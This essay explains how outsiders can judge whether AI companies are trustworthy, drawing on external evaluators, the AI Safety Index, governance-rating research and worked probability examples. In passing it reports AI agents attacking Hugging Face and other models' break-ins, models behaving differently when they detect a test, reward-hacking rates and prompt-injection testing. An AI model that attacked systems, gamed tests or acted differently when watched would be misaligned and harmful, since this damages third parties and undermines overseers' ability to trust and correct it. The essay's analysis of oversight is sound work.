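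The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. Donald Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September and called it "morally binding". The one-page accord does not specify how outside reviews should work, so a company can meet it with a generous arrangement or a very limited one. Signing it is therefore poor evidence of trustworthiness, particularly since all five AI developers compared here did.

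### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Evaluators who depend on a company for access may soften their reports without being asked. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They edited their report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said that, apart from redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that some of their decisions about the report were shaped by the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

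This admission makes METR more believable but also shows the pressure is real. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

METR has still published unwelcome results. In May, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that speeds up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It criticised Anthropic for, among other things, relying on a small staff survey. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access later in the year. Other companies might not tolerate such criticism, but this record is better evidence of METR's independence than any statement about its values.

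Researchers find it harder to evaluate a company's AI systems without an invitation. Stanford HAI, a university institute, reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found their treatment of independent evaluation "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Researchers acting in good faith had to wait for approval from unresponsive access programmes or risk losing their accounts.

Companies also have legitimate worries about security. An evaluator may work with several competitors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year, although it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. Stricter security at the evaluator can address these worries without giving the company control over the findings.

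### Checking models but not decisions

An evaluator might confirm that a safeguard stops 95% of attacks without learning that managers had overruled a request to delay the release. thezvi thinks an evaluator's main job is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, and he objects that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers this. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Anthropic's terms already let METR publish findings about the company's practices and about incidents, but METR has not yet published a report under them.

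A narrow assessment can give a company a better reputation than it has earned. If Apollo finds that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to deceive their developers, that will be useful, but it won't show whether OpenAI tells its customers about incidents. Readers should credit a company only for what the evaluator examined, and look for the evaluator's list of questions it couldn't answer.

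Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that critics compare private AI evaluators to accountants with conflicts of interest and want states to regulate instead. The comparison is fair. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud. In 2002 Congress banned auditors of listed American companies from selling those companies most kinds of consulting, but no such ban covers AI evaluators.

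### Monitoring as the weak point

The law professor Stavros Gadinis thinks Anthropic writes good rules and explains its main decisions clearly, but that it "remains exposed on monitoring". Gadinis points to five decades of corporate scandals, including Enron and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in which insiders knew of problems well before outsiders did. He also cites warnings in Anthropic's prospectus that the company's models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

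Anthropic replies that embedded evaluators address this weakness. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, who can spot risks early because they have the same information as the bank. Discussing METR's study, McCandlish similarly argued that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture.

The comparison with bank examiners supports part of Anthropic's case, though the company admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't ask them to leave, but they can still fail. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. METR has less power than those supervisors, because it can publish a warning but can't order Anthropic to do anything. An evaluator who relies on monitoring records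 also can't find what the monitoring missed.

Anthropic could reduce one of these problems without waiting for a new law. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. If the trustees chose the reviewer, the choice would belong to people with no stake in Anthropic's share price, much as Gujarat stopped factories from choosing their own auditors.

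## Combining the evidence into a judgement

Evidence about an AI company often conflicts. OpenAI's Foundation can halt a release, for example, but California alleges that the company misled the public about its safety tests. An outsider has to decide how much weight to give each piece for the question she is asking.

### How the kinds of evidence compare

| | Structural evidence | Stated commitments | Observed conduct |
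|---|---|---|---|
| How hard it is to fake | Hard to misstate in a legal filing, but easy to make look stronger than it is | Easy, unless a law or contract enforces them | Hard if it cost a lot and others saw it |
| How fast it goes out of date | Slowly, until someone amends the charter | Overnight, if the company withdraws them | Within months, as staff and models change |
| Whether it bears on new situations | Yes, because it shows who would decide | Only if the wording covers the situation | Only if the situation resembles an old one |
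| Whether outsiders can check it | Often, except for private agreements | They can check the wording, but often not compliance | They can test products, but rarely see internal work |

Structural evidence is the best guide to how a company will make a decision it has never faced, but outsiders have to keep checking it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI was still claiming in court to be a benefit corporation a year after it had given up that status.

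Commitments are the easiest of the three to fake. Reviewers for the index found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring statements that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Even a detailed internal policy can mislead. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

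Conduct is the best evidence about anything a company does every day, but a much weaker guide to rare decisions.

### Two invented companies

Suppose most of the directors at a company called Alder own no shares in it, and they can halt any release. Alder has had three data breaches in two years and reported two of them months late. At a second company, Birch, one founder controls every decision, so nobody else can stop a launch. Outside security auditors have confirmed that Birch has had no serious breach in five years.

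The table gives an illustrative likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, with figures above 1 counting in the company's favour. Both companies start at 50%.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| **Will it protect customers' data?** | | |
| Structure | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Record | 0.2 | 5 |
| Combined ratio | 0.24 | 4 |
| Probability | 19% | 80% |
| **Will it halt a very profitable model that fails a safety test?** | | |
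| Structure | 4 | 0.25 |
| Record | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Combined ratio | 2.8 | 0.325 |
| Probability | 74% | 25% |

Alder's record gets a ratio of 0.2 on data because companies that are careless with data are perhaps five times as likely to have such a record as careful ones. Its board is barely relevant to that question, since directors don't run the servers. The board matters a great deal when judging whether Alder would halt a model, but the breaches are only a mild sign of carelessness and poor candour there.

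Birch is far ahead on customer data and Alder is far ahead on halting a model. Averaging the two answers would give Alder 47% and Birch 52%, which would help neither a customer nor a person worried about dangerous models. The starting estimate doesn't affect which organisation ranks higher on each question. A sceptic who began at 20% on the halting question would put Alder at 41% and Birch at 8%.

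Which company ranks higher on halting a model depends on whether formal powers work. If Alder's structure has a ratio of g and Birch's has a ratio of 1/g, Alder stays ahead only if 0.7g is greater than 1.3/g, which means g must be above about 1.36. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back, an outsider might conclude that such powers are nearly useless and set g at 1, which would put Birch ahead, at 57% to Alder's 41%. Two people can agree on every fact about these companies and still rank them differently if they disagree about what happens when a board tries to use its powers.

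Some conduct can also make up for weak structure. Suppose Birch had once held back a finished model for three months, at great expense and without public pressure. If that act had a likelihood ratio of 3, it would raise the probability that Birch would halt a dangerous model from 25% to 49%. Another five years without a data breach would barely change that probability.

### Counting the same evidence twice

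Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the right answer only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose an outsider starts at even odds and finds three favourable signals, each with a ratio of 2. If they are independent, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, and the probability is 89%. If the signals are a company's safety report, a news article about the report and a blogger's summary of the article, the outsider has learned only what is in the report, so the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability is 67%.

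Most real cases fall in between. If the journalist had also interviewed two employees, the article might contribute a ratio of 1.3. If the blogger had spotted a mistake in a competitor's criticism of the report, the summary might contribute 1.1. With both, the combined ratio would be about 2.9 and the probability 74%.

Ratings of AI companies can share evidence. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety frameworks, supplied the Future of Life Institute with indicators and evidence for one of the six parts of the institute's index. The institute's own reviewers did the scoring, so the two ratings are partly independent. But if SaferAI had misread a company's framework, both ratings could contain the mistake, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked.

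Negative evidence can also be counted more than once. The attack on Hugging Face was a single event, but it led to reports by OpenAI and METR, a lawsuit and hundreds of articles. METR's investigators saw the agents' written reasoning, so their report added new evidence, whereas an article that repeated the number of agents added none. An outsider can check for overlap by tracing each item back to whoever first observed the fact, then asking whether the item would still hold if that person were wrong.

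### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 is the best-known attempt to combine evidence about AI companies into a single grade. It covers the five companies compared so far, three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) and the French company Mistral. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. This was the first time xAI did not answer.

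Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and decided how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The letter means little near a grade boundary. For example, the institute lists OpenAI's score as a C+ in its text but a C in its table.

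The governance and current-harms domains most closely match the division between structure and conduct. The companies rank as follows on each domain's grade alone.

| Company | Overall score | Governance | Place | Current harms | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 1 | B− | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2 | C | 2= |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | 3 | C | 2= |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 4 | D− | 6= |
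| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 6= | C− | 4= |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | 5 | C− | 4= |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 6= | F | 8= |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 6= | D− | 6= |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 6= | F | 8= |

The same three companies lead on both governance and current harms, so either ranking gives the same answer to a reader choosing between Anthropic and xAI. The rankings differ more further down. Meta drops from fourth on governance to joint sixth on current harms, partly because of its record on children's safety. Z.ai rises from joint last to joint fourth. Its models do fairly well on safety benchmarks, but it has published neither a safety framework nor a clear governance structure. A reader might reasonably prefer Z.ai to Meta when choosing a chatbot, but prefer Meta when asking who could stop a dangerous release.

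The correlation between the two columns of grades is about 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This figure is rough because it covers only nine companies. The correlation may arise because well-governed companies cause less harm, or because reviewers who admire a company grade it generously on everything.

### What the two grades leave out

Three of the four indicators in the governance grade concern whistleblowing and only one concerns the company's legal structure, so the grade covers structure less than its name suggests. Who can halt a release falls under a different domain, safety frameworks. There, the reviewers objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body. They also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

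Some of the governance evidence was also old. The institute reused its description of Anthropic's structure from summer 2025, when the company still expected the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose most of the board. Reviewers who relied on that description did not account for the share that now gives the founders 50.1% of the general votes. Anthropic's B may still be fair, but it was given for a structure the company no longer has.

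The current-harms grade has a similar problem. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins at the end of July. Four of the nine indicators are benchmarks, which test how models behave in prepared situations. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

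The B− also combines very different kinds of conduct. A reviewer praised Anthropic's firm limits on domestic surveillance, but the panel also criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, and that the use did not break the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. A reader who cares mainly about military use should read this evidence directly, because the grade also reflects Anthropic's benchmark results and how well it protects users' privacy.

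Grades can change quickly in the middle of the table. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, xAI came fourth with 1.17. Seven months later it came seventh with 0.65. But only 0.15 points had separated fourth place from seventh in December, so a small change in score could move a company several places. The institute also added two indicators, on incidents and military use, which may account for part of any change in score.

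The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A dishonest company could therefore earn a better grade than an honest one with the same practices.

### How the institute's advocacy affects the grades

The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning group and wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies to improve, so it is not a neutral observer. Some of the panel's seven reviewers also have strong public views. David Krueger, for example, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published.

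Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the institute. One gives credit for answering its survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, these two would make up a fifth of one domain, or about 3% of the total. That is at most 0.14 points, too little to change the order of the top three. But it could easily change the order of Z.ai, which answered the survey, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not, because their scores are only 0.01 apart.

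One domain, existential safety, covers companies' plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. No company got more than a D+ in it. A reader who thinks this danger is remote can leave the domain out. Averaging the other five letter grades gives Anthropic 2.8, OpenAI 2.3 and Google DeepMind 2.1, so the order stays the same.

The institute's views probably affect how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank, because a strict panel would mark everyone down. The claim that Anthropic is ahead of xAI is therefore more reliable than the claim that Anthropic deserves only a C+.

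### Other indexes, other orders

Other ratings rank AI companies differently because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House commitments and put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what companies disclose about their models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the index's 2025 edition, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle and xAI got 14. The Future of Life Institute didn't grade IBM.

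One company can do well on one product test and badly on another. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker of how models behave as agents. One of its tests looks for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Another test measures how easily attackers can take control of a model by hiding instructions in the text it reads. A different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best on this test, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time. The hidden-instruction test matters more for an agent that reads strangers' emails, and the reward-hacking test matters more for one that writes software.

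Readers should also check the raters for conflicts of interest. Gray Swan says it funds these evaluations itself and controls the findings. But its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, whose model came first for reward hacking.

### Whether governance ratings predict trouble

Grades for AI companies are too new for anyone to know whether a good one predicts good behaviour. Governance ratings of ordinary companies have a longer history, but when Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010) tested four commercial ratings of American companies in *Rating the ratings*, they concluded that the ratings did not give shareholders useful information.

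Daines and colleagues took four raters' ratings of companies from the end of 2005 and looked at what happened to the companies next. If the raters had been measuring the same quality, their ratings should have agreed. In a 2008 draft of the study, Daines and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.48 for one pair of raters and correlations close to zero for the other five pairs.

They also checked whether the ratings could identify companies that would later have to correct their accounts. GovernanceMetrics International's rating did best. Of 1,489 companies with that rating, 108 later made a correction.

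| Warning system | Companies flagged | Of these, later corrected their accounts | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial figures alone | 98 | 11 | 1.6 |
| Financial figures and the rating | 240 | 28 | 1.7 |

With the rating added, the system caught 17 more of the companies that went on to correct their accounts, but it also raised 125 more false alarms. A flag from the combined system raised the estimated chance of a correction from about 7% to 12%. The system was tested on the same companies it was fitted to, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

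Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) relied mainly on structural facts, such as director independence and takeover defences, and its rating predicted almost nothing. A rating from Audit Integrity, which examined how companies did their accounts, predicted lawsuits and later profits somewhat better. This suggests that outsiders can learn more from a company's conduct than from its formal arrangements. However, the study covered routine business outcomes and did not test rare conflicts between profit and safety, where structure should matter most.

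In *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*, Gwynne quotes Ian Gow, one of the researchers, advising the raters' clients, "Don't pay for this stuff." Guest and Nerino (2019), however, argue that the ratings contain independent information about governance. They found that when ISS downgraded a company, its shares returned −1.14% over three days. The fall shows that investors took the downgrades seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the downgraded companies went on to behave worse.

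### Why raters disagree

Sustainability ratings, which investors use to judge companies' environmental, social and governance performance, are closer to the AI Safety Index because they also combine many different qualities. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies and found an average correlation of 0.54 between pairs of agencies, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. The agencies agreed least about governance, where the average correlation was 0.30.

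Credit raters all estimate the chance that a borrower will fail to pay, whereas sustainability raters first have to decide what to measure. Berg and colleagues sorted the sustainability raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and split the disagreement between the ratings into three parts.

- **Measurement** accounted for 56%. Two agencies might both rate how a company treats its workers, but one counts how many leave and the other counts lawsuits.
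- **Scope** accounted for 38%. One agency includes lobbying, for example, while another ignores it.
- **Weight** accounted for only 6%. This covers disagreement about how much each category should count.

If AI ratings are similar, whether governance counts for a sixth or a third of a company's grade matters much less than how the reviewers measured governance. A reader comparing two ratings should start with the indicators. The AI Safety Index bases its governance grade on three questions about whistleblowing and one about legal structure. Another rater could fairly choose four questions about who can dismiss whom.

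Berg and colleagues also found that agencies that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. This halo effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. It may also partly explain why governance and current-harms grades are so similar in the AI Safety Index, where the same expert could grade a company in several domains.

The ratings still contain some information. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that sustainability scores, though noisy, had a real relationship with share returns. They opposed requiring all rating agencies to use one method, because companies would learn to manipulate it. For AI companies, too, several imperfect ratings with different methods are probably more useful than one official grade, provided readers check how much the ratings rely on the same evidence.

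### How sure different people need to be

The probability that justifies relying on a company depends on what a person gains if the company is trustworthy and loses if it is not. Relying on it makes sense when

probability of trustworthiness > loss ÷ (loss + gain).

The figures below are illustrative.

| Who | What they need to know | Probability needed | What should prompt a new judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
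| Customer with ordinary documents | Whether the company protects data | 75% | A breach reported late, new terms on data use |
| Customer with medical records | The same | 95% | The same, or a failed security audit |
| Applicant for a safety job | Whether the company acts on bad test results | 50% | Restrictive exit papers, specific claims from people who left |
| Investor | Whether managers are honest with shareholders | Depends on the price | New share classes, deals with managers' other companies |
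| Regulator deciding to skip an inspection | Whether the company controls dangerous models | 99% | An incident that someone else discovered, an evaluator losing access |

A **customer** with ordinary documents might lose three times as much from a leak as she gains from using the product, so she needs to be at least 75% sure that her documents won't leak. Birch, at 80%, is good enough for her. For a customer with medical records, the loss might be 19 times the gain, which raises the threshold to 95%, and neither Alder nor Birch reaches it. Who controls the board matters little to either customer, but both would have good reason to reassess if a new owner had a different attitude to data.

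A **job applicant** who wants to work on safety can resign if she has misjudged the company, which limits her loss. If her gain and loss are equal she needs 50%, so she could join Alder, at 74%, but not Birch, at 25%. If leaving would cost her shares or her freedom to criticise the company, the loss might be three times the gain. She would then need 75%, and Alder would just miss it. She should therefore ask to see the exit papers before she signs anything. (Some people would choose Birch because they hope to improve it, but they should then not count on the company to listen.)

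An **investor** can make up for doubt by paying less. Suppose a share is worth $100 if the managers are honest with shareholders and $40 if they are not. At a price of $80, the investor needs to be more than 67% sure that they are honest, but at $60, only more than 33% sure. Investors' interests can also conflict with the public's. Alder's willingness to halt a profitable model protects the public, but a shareholder who cares only about returns could see it as a risk. An investor's confidence in a company is therefore poor evidence that other people can rely on it.

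A regulator acts for people who never chose to rely on the company. If an inspection costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm at a company with dangerous practices, the regulator should inspect whenever the chance of such practices is above 1%. Ordering a company to stop requires stronger evidence because a mistaken order is more expensive. If a halt costs $500 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm from a dangerous model, the regulator should order it only when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 50%. The law may require stronger proof.

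### When to change a judgement

People who rely on a company should decide in advance what would change their minds, because they will be tempted to excuse bad news about a company they like. They should also set a date to reassess it. xAI's fall in the AI Safety Index took seven months, so a judgement about an AI company is probably out of date after half a year, even if nothing dramatic has happened.

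One serious event can outweigh a long good record. Suppose a hospital is 95% sure that a company protects its data, and then learns that the company hid a breach for two months. If careless companies are ten times as likely as careful ones to do this, the hospital's confidence should fall to 66%, which is too low for medical records or even ordinary documents.

Trust takes much longer to rebuild, because a careless company can also pass an ordinary check. Suppose a clean inspection is only 1.2 times as likely at a company that controls its models well as at a careless one. A regulator who started out 80% confident that a company controls its models well would need 18 clean inspections in a row to reach 99%, even if the inspections were independent. A single hidden incident like the one the hospital discovered would cancel out about 13 of them.
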